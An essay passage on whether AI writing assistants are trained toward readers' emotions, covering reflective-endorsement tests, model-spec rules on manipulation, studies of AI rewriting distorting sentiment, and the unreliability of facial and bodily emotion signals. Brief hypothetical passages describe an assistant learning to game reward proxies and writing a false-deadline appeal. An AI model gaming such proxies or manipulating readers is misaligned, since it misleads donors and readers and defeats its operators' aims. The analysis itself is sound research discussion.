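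The test compares a trajectory with its alternatives, so it doesn't count sadness or expense as a failure. The donor may miss her $50 and the story's reader may have cried for an hour, but $D_{\text{refl}}$ stays low unless they would have preferred another version. The result depends heavily on which versions count, and Kanwal and Tran leave that open. A charity would find the test harder to pass if its readers could choose "no letter at all" as the revision.

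The formula also doesn't require the reader to know the truth. The trajectory includes the donor's beliefs, but these can be false. A donor who never discovers that the charity made up the deadline may be content, and then the letter passes. Kanwal and Tran address this with a separate condition, epistemic integrity, which requires that the expected error in any belief that influences a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. The invented deadline fails this condition as soon as the donor believes it, whatever she thinks later. An operator that wants endorsement with full knowledge therefore needs both conditions, or has to tell readers the facts before asking whether they endorse the letter.

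A further condition limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences away from how they would have developed under some baseline, such as never receiving the letter. Without such a limit, an assistant could pass the endorsement test by turning readers into people who approve of it. This risk is one reason to doubt readers' later judgements.

Kanwal and Tran maximize an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, and these conditions only restrict how the system may pursue it. (They write that a policy is admissible "if" it passes the endorsement test and "only if" it passes the others, but they present all the tests as restrictions, so it makes most sense to treat endorsement as necessary but not sufficient.) Their proposal therefore leaves less room for over-optimization than using endorsement as the reward. An assistant that only has to meet an endorsement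 threshold gains nothing from gladness beyond it, although it may learn to write drafts that only just pass.

### Whose standpoint, and when

If people's preferences change, someone has to decide which preferences to judge by. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of work by Carroll and colleagues, developers already make this choice without saying so. Systems that learn by imitating people favour the preferences those people started with. Recommender systems that maximize engagement favour people's preferences in the moment, and optimizing measured emotion would do the same. Training on human feedback favours evaluations made after the interaction.

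Carroll and colleagues also considered a more cautious standard that doesn't favor the person's preferences at any one moment. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this standard and, as Kanwal and Tran point out, a system following it would probably often do nothing. Because a donor might hate all appeals, the charity could never write to anyone. Advocates of reflective endorsement accept the risk of choosing one standpoint because they think the later one deserves more weight. By then the donor has seen what her gift did and has had time to consider whether she approves of her reasons for giving.

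The test still has to specify when "later" is. The donor may be pleased the next morning, annoyed two weeks later when her rent is due, and pleased again when the charity sends a photograph of the rebuilt house. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their test depends on the choice of $T$, and suggest that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. The test also considers only one person's history, while a fundraising letter reaches thousands of people. An operator would have to decide what share of readers must pass, and whether a few who feel badly used can outweigh many who are mildly pleased.

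### What AI developers have committed to

Two leading AI companies already use ideas close to reflective endorsement in the published rules for their models, though mainly for the benefit of users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says Claude should not flatter users or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, which is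 close to Booth's comparison.

The constitution also forbids Claude to manipulate people. Claude may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If it expects people to be upset on learning how it influenced them, it should take that as a warning sign. To apply this test, Claude has to predict whether they would endorse the influence. But the rule covers what Claude itself sincerely tells people. When Claude helps write a persuasive text that a user will send out under their own name, the limits come from its more general duty to avoid harm.

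Readers are also in a weaker position than users because they are not Claude's principals. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people, whose interests it should only take into account. When a charity drafts its letter with Claude, the charity is a principal and its donors belong to the second group. The constitution's guidance on that group mostly concerns people who take part in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them without representing their interests. A donor who opens the letter a week later has not taken part in the conversation. Claude still has grounds to refuse to write the invented deadline, because of its general commitment to avoiding harm, but the passage about what people would endorse on reflection protects the charity's staff and not the donor.

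OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the part that comes closest to reflective endorsement. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, rather than optimize for immediate approval. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

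The angry email is a task for a writing assistant, and the rule is meant to spare the writer regret. The person who would have received the email benefits only by luck. The warning about predictions is also relevant to readers, though OpenAI doesn't apply it to them. An operator that trained a model to forecast readers' endorsement and then stopped asking readers would be replacing their judgement with its own forecast.

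Other parts of the Spec do cover third parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care", another of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected by what the model does and following social and professional norms. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Mowshowitz says the revision left unchanged, also prohibit using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A charity that sent a false deadline to 100,000 people would seem to break that rule. OpenAI's rules therefore give readers some protection against the worst letters, but, like Anthropic's, they apply the test of what someone would think on reflection to the user.

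Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that fairness requires people to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does, so that they can question it. If OpenAI applied this argument to readers, it would help them more than any of these rules. A donor can't understand or question how AI is treating her unless someone tells her that an assistant wrote the letter and what its operator had trained it to achieve.

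## The case for leaving the aim to the writer

The first two answers give the operator a number to raise. People who hold the third view think an assistant shouldn't have such a target, because the person using it already has something to say. The writer of the story about the dying parent may want to know which readers cried and what they thought a week later, but is free to ignore both and keep the last page as it is, even if most readers wanted a kinder one.

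### Finding out what the feeling is

R. G. Collingwood gave this view its main philosophical support in *The Principles of Art* (1938). Craft, in his sense, is skill at reaching an end known in advance, as when a joiner can give the measurements of a table before making it. A comedian who wants a laugh and a political speaker who wants indignation both practise a craft, because they choose the audience's feeling first and then look for something that will produce it. An artist starts with a disturbance they can't yet identify, and can only say "I don't know what I feel". A poet finds out what the feeling is by writing the poem.

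This is a problem for the formula an engineer might draw from Tolstoy, which minimizes the gap between what readers feel at each passage and what the writer wants to convey there, $w_t$. If Collingwood is right, the writer has no values of $w_t$ to enter. Someone may start writing about grief and discover by the third page that they mostly feel relief, or anger at a brother who stayed away. An assistant set to "grief" would then correct the passages where the writer had begun to get the feeling right.

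He also thinks that a target emotion is too general. Someone who sets out to make an audience sad can use anything that produces sadness, whereas a poet is trying to get one particular sadness clear. He warns writers against naming emotions for the same reason, since calling something "dreadful" describes terror without expressing it. Valence and arousal are even more general than sadness or terror. He dismisses critics who judge a poem by tabulating the reactions of people who don't know who wrote it, or by counting the emotions that a psychologist can record in one listener. Jaques and colleagues tested their sketches in much the same two ways.

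Collingwood still thinks the audience matters. Artists can deceive themselves about what they feel, so they look for agreement "on the faces" of the people they address, and begin to doubt the work if they don't find it. But an audience may reject a work because it makes them conscious of something painful, so artists have to interpret the evidence a reaction gives them and be able to carry on after this kind of rejection.

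Collingwood goes too far in saying that no true artist can set out to write a tragedy or an elegy, since that would mean knowing the emotion before expressing it. Someone whose mother has just died can surely decide to write an elegy. Dilworth (2004), in *Artistic Expression as Interpretation*, argues that the theory can't even account for genuinely creative work, and that artists interpret their initial emotions rather than express them. The third view needs only a weaker claim, that writers often change their aim as they write and an assistant shouldn't hold them to the first one. Even that claim applies less to later drafts. Once the author knows that the story is about relief, making the relief clear to strangers is partly a matter of technique. Collingwood could accept this because he allowed that one work can be both art and craft, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's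 Aesthetics* explains.

### The charity already knows

The charity can specify its letter much as the joiner specifies a table. It wants readers to feel enough compassion to give. Collingwood would call the letter magic, his term for the craft of arousing emotions for use in practical life. His examples include war dances, hymns and school songs. Unlike amusement, which lets people discharge a feeling on the spot, magic leaves them still feeling it and ready to act. He thinks every healthy society needs magic. A target emotion is therefore a correct specification for the letter, and his argument gives the operator no reason to avoid one.

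It also doesn't rule out the invented deadline. Collingwood counts damaging other people's morale among the functions of magic, as when a war dance frightens an enemy who happens to be watching. For the letter, the third view has to rely on a simpler argument about responsibility. The charity is responsible for what it sends, knows its donors and will have to write to them again next year, while the operator mostly sees scores. That is a reason to let the charity choose the feeling, but it is weaker than the claim that nobody can choose the feeling in advance.

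### Information for the writer, or a target for the model

Suppose software predicts a sadness of 8 out of 10 for a story's last page. The assistant can show the writer this number as information and let them decide what to do, in which case the number has no effect if the writer ignores it. Or the assistant can treat the number as a target and favor drafts that score higher, or lower, even if the writer ignores the number or never looks at it. In a middle arrangement, the writer sets the target and the assistant finds the words.

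*EmoArc* (Amin, Özdemir and colleagues, 2026) presents a text editor that shows writers the emotions measured in their text and lets them set targets. One graph plots emotions such as sadness and surprise sentence by sentence, and another shows the levels for the selected sentence as bars. The figures come from a classifier, a model that assigns emotion labels to text. Writers can revise by hand and watch the graphs change, or drag the bars to new levels and have a language model rewrite the sentence to match. An undo button restores the original.

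Twenty-four people with varied experience of creative writing tried three versions of the editor in a 90-minute session. With each version they added two or three sentences to a text they had been given.

| | Plain editor | Graphs only | Graphs and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for creativity (average, out of 100) | 52.8 | 67.9 | 74.8 |
| Sense of being the author (median, out of 7) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
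| People who preferred this version | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The graphs alone accounted for most of the gain in creativity, and people who used them felt no less like the author. The further gain from rewriting was too small to rule out chance, and it came with a weaker sense of authorship. One participant saw from the graph that a sentence wasn't conveying what they meant, and fixed it by changing a word or two. Another felt lazy for letting the AI do the work. These results support giving writers information and leaving the words to them, but 20 of the 24 participants preferred the version that rewrote their sentences.

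An example from Amin and colleagues also bears out Collingwood's warning about naming emotions. The classifier scored a sentence about people walking in hunger and grief at 79 percent for sadness and zero for surprise. The user lowered the sadness bar and raised the surprise bar. In the model's new sentence, the walkers find "unexpected" strength "to their astonishment". The model raised the classifier's surprise score by adding words for surprise.

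The study collected ratings only from the writers, so it doesn't measure how readers responded. Some of the writers disagreed with the classifier about their own sentences. Adding a few lines to someone else's story also gives a writer little chance to discover a feeling, so the experiment doesn't test Collingwood's main claim.

Grammarly's Reader Reactions simulates a reader chosen by the writer. It comes closer to only providing information, because the writer decides which of its suggestions to accept. Its predictions are mostly about comprehension. In Grammarly's *Predict your impact with Reader Reactions*, a professor who tested it on a class memo reports that it flagged things like missing attachments. For the charity, it might predict that a donor will ask how soon the money reaches the family. Grammarly also promises users the response they want, and mentions no limit on what that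 response may be.

### What polishing does to a writer's feeling

An assistant with no aim of its own should be able to tidy a text without changing its feeling. Current models can't reliably do this. Maddox (2026), in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?*, describes a Warwick Business School experiment with 50,000 tweets about climate change, posted from 2019 to 2021. The researchers had a model rephrase them (GPT-4, according to Startups Magazine's *Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment, according to academics*). Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, and the negative ones changed somewhat more. The effect persisted when the researchers told the model to preserve the sentiment, asked it to focus on grammar, or used a more advanced model. *CLEAR* (2025) reports a similar shift towards neutral when Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments.

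Two other studies found that models add emotional language when they revise people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, each with an expert's comments, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three AI models. The students' use of emotional words typically changed by less than 5 percent, while the models increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories, and emotion words became 14.4 percent more frequent.

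These results may be compatible. The team that found a drift towards neutral measured the balance between positive and negative language, while the other two teams counted emotional words of every kind. A text that gains both "heartbroken" and "grateful" has more emotional words but may still score closer to neutral. The teams also studied different models and kinds of text. On Collingwood's account, neither change helps the writer, because the drift towards neutral weakens the feeling and the added emotional words label it.

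The changes van Nuenen found would particularly affect the story about the dying parent. The rewritten stories had about 9 percent fewer first-person pronouns, fewer words such as "because", and more phrases such as "looking back". Their narrators sounded more like people who had already understood events than people in the middle of them. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the overall change by only 32 percent. It removed about half of the increase in emotion words, compared with 10 to 15 percent of the loss of the first person.

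Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an AI model. Those who had it write much of the essay felt the result was less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as people who had no AI. The 28 who used it sparingly, mainly for information and advice, reported no such loss. This fits the third view well, but participants chose how to use the model, so those who cared most about their own voice may have used it less.

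*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports what readers thought writers felt, which counting words can't establish. In the main study, 1,501 British writers each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals, then edited AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, writers came across as 9.1 points more hopeful on a 100-point scale and 3.7 points less angry. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across, but they preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases and edited it in only 23 percent. In a follow-up, warning writers about distortions they were likely to object to made no reliable difference.

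About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Collingwood would take this seriously, because he thinks people who understand a poem express their own feelings in the poet's words. He also urges artists to steal from each other "with both hands". An angry writer might read a calmer paragraph and recognize it as what they had meant. They might also accept it because it reads smoothly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

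For the operator, then, a writer's approval is also a proxy. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely come from training models to produce text that human raters favour. An operator that rewards its assistant whenever a writer keeps a suggestion has chosen a target that favours hope over anger, though it may believe it has left the aim to the writer. Some writers also later regret messages an assistant drafted for them.

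The operator could reward fidelity instead. Röttger and colleagues tried this for political stance, because AI had made writers seem more extreme. One reward model predicted where readers would place the writer on the issue after reading a draft $d$, which can be written $\hat{s}(d)$. A second model used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place them after reading their own paragraph, $\hat{s}_w$. The system generated several drafts and kept the one with the smallest gap,

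$$|\hat{s}(d) - \hat{s}_w|.$$

This cut the exaggeration by 54.6 percent, whereas an instruction to preserve the writer's stance had made no significant difference. But writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent, probably because the chosen drafts also made them seem less clear and less confident. An operator could apply the same method to anger or grief, but might lose customers to a competitor whose assistant flatters them.

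### When the writer wants to exploit readers

Fidelity to the writer does not help the reader if the writer's aim is bad. If a charity asks for an invented deadline, an assistant that simply serves its user will write a convincing one. Writers who want to persuade also have a reason to welcome distortion. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs that most changed how their writers came across shifted readers' opinions by 2.87 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. AI paragraphs that changed that impression little had no significant advantage.

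Defenders of the third view can reply that the assistant needs a limit on means but not a target. A limit rules out some drafts but, unlike a target, doesn't rank the rest, so the writer still chooses among them. Suppose the charity has three drafts: a harrowing account of the ruined house, a dry table of damage, and a letter with a false deadline. A rule against deceiving donors about facts excludes the third. An operator optimizing arousal would then choose the harrowing account, and one optimizing endorsement would choose whichever remaining draft it expected donors to approve of later. Under the third view, the charity chooses, and it may prefer the table.

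The limit has to apply to how the text produces feeling rather than to how strongly readers feel, because a ceiling on feeling would penalize an honest account of a terrible flood. It also has to account for what readers believe they are reading, since invented deadlines are acceptable in a novel. False statements in a letter are easy to judge, but harder cases require a test for manipulative means. Whoever writes that test, presumably the operator, has to take a side between writers and readers. But the operator would still decide much less than if it set the target. For example, if a donor really has offered to match every gift until midnight, the limit allows the assistant to mention the deadline, and the charity decides whether to include it.

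## What faces and bodies reveal about a reader's feelings

An operator that trains on readers' reactions and a writer who only looks at them both depend on claims such as "this reader felt sad here". Supporting such a claim takes software to detect a change, such as a lowered brow or a burst of sweat, and someone to infer the feeling behind it. That inference is stronger when the sign is reliable, meaning it usually appears when the feeling is present, and specific, meaning it rarely appears otherwise. A smoke alarm that goes off at every fire, but also whenever someone makes toast, is reliable but not specific.

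### Scowls and smiles

Many people, including some scientists, believe that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors, compares this belief with more than 1,000 published findings. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to arouse one of these emotions, ask what they feel, and record whether the expected expression appears. The largest analysis in the review pools 76 studies with 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of an expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31, so either one accounts for about a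 tenth of the variation in the other.

*Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. Angry people may also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when they have a stomach ache or are concentrating, as readers often are.

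Most studies don't report how often a face appears without its emotion, so nobody knows how specific most expressions are to a particular emotion. The examples Barrett and her co-authors found are discouraging. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks as well as the lips and is supposedly a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did. If people smile largely for each other's benefit, someone alone with a short story has little reason to smile at it, however much they enjoy it.

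People asked to pose fear or anger make the stereotypical face much more often than they do when they actually feel those emotions. A program trained on posed photographs would therefore learn what people think emotions look like. Even skilled posing varies, however. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

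*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among the emotions that seem to lack a distinctive expression. A great deal of fiction is about jealousy and regret, so a webcam could miss the feelings an author was trying to convey.

In a 2017 competition, 38 programs tried to identify facial movements in everyday photographs, and accuracy fell below 83 percent, compared with over 90 percent for the best programs under laboratory conditions. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but even a program that detected facial movements perfectly would still have to infer the feeling. India New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions* (2026) describes an analysis, led by Barrett, of why machine learning has not settled the scientific dispute about how people form and express emotions.

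All of this research lacks an objective measure of emotion. To test whether a scowl indicates anger, a researcher needs another way of knowing who is angry. Most rely on what people say they feel. This weakens the argument that operators should trust sensors because people describe their own feelings badly, since bad descriptions would also make the evidence for what the sensor readings mean less reliable.

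### One scowling reader

Suppose that the operator wants to know whether the charity's letter makes people angry, and its software detects every scowl. Assume that 10 percent of readers are angry, that 35 percent of angry readers scowl, and that 10 percent of the others do too. Out of 1,000 readers, 100 are angry and 35 of those scowl. Of the 900 who aren't angry, 90 scowl. The probability that a scowling reader is angry is therefore

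$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.10}{0.35 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.035}{0.125} = 0.28.$$

The scowl raises the probability that a reader is angry from 10 to 28 percent, but 65 of the 100 angry readers never scowl. An operator that cut every sentence at which a reader scowled would mostly be responding to people who weren't angry but were concentrating or had some other reason to lower their brows.

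The 35 percent is generous, because it is the highest average that the pooled analysis found for any of the six emotions. With Barrett's 25 percent for anger, the chance that a scowling reader is angry falls to 22 percent. The share of non-angry readers who scowl matters even more, and most studies leave it out. If we keep the 35 percent but assume that this share is 5 percent, a scowl would indicate anger 44 percent of the time. If the share were 20 percent, as it might be for a difficult text, that would fall to 16 percent.

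### Averages over many readers

Critics think the review uses the wrong test. In a separate article that APS summarizes, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner write that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one. They want researchers to measure the voice, the head and the rest of the body too, to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile. Barrett and her co-authors accept that facial movements carry information. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of that information holds across different people and situations.

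*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides some of the best evidence for the critics. It analyzes how thousands of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos, and finds at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. Viewers' facial movements predicted the average experience of each video very accurately, although individuals varied a lot. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, but many expressions were subtler in Japan. An operator that compared smiles across countries without adjusting for this could wrongly conclude that Japanese readers enjoyed a story less.

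An operator may need only averages, since it wants to know which of two texts works better and may not care what any particular reader felt. If a second letter angers 30 percent of its readers, then under the same assumptions as before, 175 out of 1,000 people scowl at it, compared with 125 at the first letter. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the operator could correctly conclude that the second letter angers more readers, even though it can't tell which readers were angry.

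However, the ranking is correct only if both letters make the same share of readers who aren't angry scowl. Suppose a third letter angers 10 percent of people but contains a complicated table that makes 16 percent of the others scowl in concentration. About 179 people scowl, and the operator ranks this letter as the most infuriating. Averaging over more readers removes individual quirks but not an error that the text causes. An assistant trained on these averages could learn to remove anything that takes effort to read.

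### The search for bodily fingerprints

Even if faces are ambiguous, changes elsewhere in the body might show which emotion a person feels. The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs involuntarily, and a pulse is harder to fake than a smile. According to one long-standing theory, each emotion has an autonomic "fingerprint", a pattern of changes that recurs when people feel that emotion and differs from the patterns of other emotions. A rival theory holds that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands. Shouting in anger requires the heart and lungs to work differently than freezing in anger does, so on this theory anger has many patterns, some of which overlap with those of fear.

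*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared the theories using 202 laboratory studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral states. Across the emotions, 59.4 percent of the bodily measures increased on average, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also differed between studies by more than chance would explain, and these differences made up at least 30 percent of the variation in about half of the averages. Whether researchers used films or imagined scenes to evoke emotions explained little of this. Barrett is also a senior author of this analysis and developed a version of the rival theory, so her opponents' evidence deserves a careful look.

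They argue that the fingerprints appear in real life but that laboratory emotions are too weak to bring them out. This might save the theory, but it wouldn't help an operator, because if a film in a laboratory is too weak, a fundraising letter probably is too. They also rely on Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarizes. Anger usually raised the heart rate and made it less variable. The direction is consistent, but it identifies anger only if other emotions don't have the same effect, and Siegel and colleagues found increases across emotions.

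A third argument is that researchers have missed the evidence by averaging their measurements. Most studies compare the mean level of a signal during a film with its mean beforehand, which would blur any pattern that lasts only a few seconds. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, therefore analyzed recordings second by second. They took eight measures of heart activity, breathing and skin from 45 healthy older adults who watched five clips of about 90 seconds, meant to arouse awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. An algorithm with no information about the clips grouped the seconds by similar bodily activity and found five such states.

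| Clip | Share of time in the clip's main state, recordings averaged over everyone | Share of time in that state, typical individual |
|---|---|---|
| Awe (landscapes) | 100% | 43% |
| Sadness (a mother receives bad news in hospital) | 92% | 30% |
| Amusement (a baby laughs at torn paper) | 78% | 45% |
| Disgust (someone removes ear wax) | 67% | 28% |
| Nurturant love (babies and animals) | 87% | 24% |

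The individual recordings support fingerprints much less strongly than the averaged ones seem to, because five equally common states would each take up 20 percent of the time by chance. How long people spent in a clip's main state was also unrelated to how strongly they said they had felt the emotion. Each emotion had only one clip, so the states might reflect the clips rather than the emotions. Pasquini and colleagues checked that brightness, contrast and sound didn't account for the differences, but the five films also differ in pace and plot. They doubt that they have found the definitive fingerprint of any emotion.

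*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* raises a similar concern about programs that learn to recognize emotions from brain or body recordings. Researchers usually choose the emotion labels first, then look for stimuli that separate them as clearly as possible. A program that succeeds may have learned to distinguish the stimuli rather than the emotions. According to Barrett and her co-authors, brain patterns have the same replication problem as autonomic ones, which matters for any model that predicts a reader's brain responses.

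Positive emotions are particularly hard to tell apart. *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films* (Kimura, Haramizu and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which happiness raised the heart rate, lowered it or left it unchanged. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, people watching the pleasant clips often reported several positive feelings at once, so there may have been no single feeling for the body to reveal. Recordings of unpleasant and pleasant feelings can also overlap. For a third of the ear-wax clip, the averaged recordings matched the state that was most common during the clip of babies and animals.

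### When the signals disagree

An operator may only need to know how strong and how pleasant a feeling was, rather than which emotion it was, and the evidence for measuring this is somewhat better. Cuve and colleagues showed 51 people 56 pictures for six seconds each and asked how each one made them feel. Pupils widened when people reported more arousal, even after the researchers allowed for the brightness of the picture. Skin conductance also rose with arousal, though the effect was small. The heart slowed more for unpleasant pictures.

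But pupil size and skin conductance didn't predict each other from one picture to the next, which is odd if both measure arousal. Pupil size was more strongly linked to arousal for pleasant pictures, and skin conductance for unpleasant ones, though some people showed the reverse. When the researchers analyzed the three signals together with the ratings, they found two main dimensions of variation. The signals and ratings both contributed to one. The other accounted for a quarter of all the variation, and the ratings contributed less than 1 percent of it. It resembled the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant, which either a plot twist or a glaring misprint could trigger in a reader.

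Readers may also hide what they feel. Someone reading the story about the dying parent may keep a straight face on a crowded train. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people who suppress their reactions to unpleasant material become more physiologically activated but report the same feelings as before. The webcam would then indicate too little emotion and the wristband too much.

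One analysis covers 78 studies in which people tried to reduce a negative emotion. On average, these attempts had small and very inconsistent effects on heart, skin and pupil measures, but medium-sized effects, consistent across studies, on the corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. Electrodes over this muscle can detect a frown too slight to see, so its activity might seem to be the best available sign that a reader dislikes something.

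### Hearts and pupils during a story

A story builds over time, unlike a picture shown for a few seconds. In the experiment with Andersen's *Ugly Duckling*, the arousal ratings and the heartbeats came from different people. The match between them therefore shows that certain passages tend to stir listeners, but not that any listener's heartbeat revealed what that person felt. Knowing which passages tend to stir listeners may be enough for an author who wants to find the strongest ones.

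*Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation* describes a similar experiment on suspense by Riese, Bauer and colleagues, who used extracts from two German novels, Storm's *The Rider on the White Horse* and Fontane's *Effi Briest*. Again, one group rated the text continuously and another listened. Towards the end of the extracts, pupil size correlated with suspense at 0.25 for Storm and 0.21 for Fontane, so suspense accounted for about 6 and 4 percent of the variation in pupil size.

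In the same article, Kaakinen and Simola report their own experiment, which measured feelings and physical signals in the same people. Thirty-nine students listened to 28 excerpts from Stephen King, some horrific and some neutral, each about 80 seconds long. A synthetic voice read them all so that no actor could add emotion. The students moved a pointer to show how aroused they felt from moment to moment while an eye tracker recorded their pupils. The horrific excerpts produced higher arousal ratings and larger pupils. Students blinked less when they felt absorbed in an excerpt, whether it was horrific or neutral.

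Pupils also widen with mental effort, for instance as a multiplication problem gets harder. An operator that rewarded large pupils could get a frightening story or one with confusing sentences. Blinks might help it tell whether readers are absorbed, but readers can also be absorbed in working out what a badly written sentence means.

In all three experiments, people listened to the text, which kept everyone at the same pace. Silent readers slow down, skip and go back, which makes it harder to match a reaction to the words that prompted it.

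### Frowning at what moves us

The emotion most relevant to the story about the dying parent may be what psychologists call being moved, a mixture of joy and sadness that people often feel at births, deaths and reconciliations. Kimura and colleagues studied it with 28 adults in Japan. To keep participants from thinking about their expressions, they said the electrodes on their faces measured skin temperature. Everyone watched six short films, one of them a neutral screensaver. One film was about a doctor who saves the life of a man who had fed and sheltered him as a boy, and another was about a man who apologizes to his grandmother. On a scale from 0 to 8 for how moved they felt, participants rated these two films 7.0 and 6.6.

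| Film | Frowning muscle | Smiling muscle | Bursts of sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor repays a kindness | more | no clear difference | more |
| The man apologizes to his grandmother | no clear difference | no clear difference | more |
| Comedy sketch | less | more | more |
| Laughing and sleeping baby | less | more | no clear difference |
| Flowers in a park | less | no clear difference | no clear difference |

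The table compares each film with the screensaver. After allowing for differences between people, the choice of film accounted for 24 percent of the variation in frowning, 20 percent in smiling and 22 percent in sweating. These effects are substantial, but the experiment was small and used only one or two films for each emotion. Heart rate fell during every film, probably because people were paying attention, and did not differ reliably between films.

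People rated the moving films about as pleasant as the comedy. Yet the film about the doctor made them frown, and neither moving film made them smile. Kimura and colleagues suggest that the frown may come from the sadness in being moved or from close attention to the story. People's expressions during a pleasant experience therefore looked much like those during an unpleasant one.

Research on chills, the shivers that some people get from music or from hearing a poem, supports the same conclusion. Chills are closely related to being moved. In earlier studies reviewed by Kimura and colleagues, activity in the frowning muscle increased during chills, along with sweating, heart rate and breathing. A listener may therefore frown at the line they like most in a poem they love.

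Suppose an operator rewards smiles and penalizes frowns, much as Jaques and colleagues did with their sketches. The author's draft includes a scene in which the dying parent, confused for weeks, suddenly recognizes her son. Readers frown and sweat, so the scene scores badly. The assistant tries a version in which she mistakes him for the plumber and they both laugh. Readers smile, and the score goes up. After enough rounds of training, the assistant stops writing the recognition scene, even though nobody told it that being moved is bad, and the readers who would have valued the scene never get to read it.

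Rewarding sweating instead wouldn't fix this, because the comedy and the moving films both made viewers sweat more than the screensaver did. The operator could reward frowning and sweating together, which would at least favor the film about the doctor over the comedy. But a false deadline might well make donors frown and sweat too, in which case the combined reward wouldn't train the assistant to prefer the mother's recognition scene to a threat.

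### Comparing a reader with themselves

The most defensible use of these signals is to compare different moments in the same person's reading. Scoring each passage against the reader's own average, as Jaques and colleagues did with faces, accounts for people who sweat easily. If the skin then responds more strongly near the recognition scene than anywhere else, and the lighting, temperature and posture haven't changed, the author has fair evidence that something there aroused this reader. The evidence is stronger if the pupils also widen, because the two signals have different weaknesses; light, for example, affects the pupils but has little effect on sweat. Averaging over a panel can then show whether the scene has the same effect on most readers.

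This would help the author, who might discover that the strongest reaction comes a page before the intended climax. It would also help the charity see whether donors respond to the photograph of the ruined kitchen or lose interest before they reach it. In both cases, the writer can use the signal to choose which passage to ask readers about.

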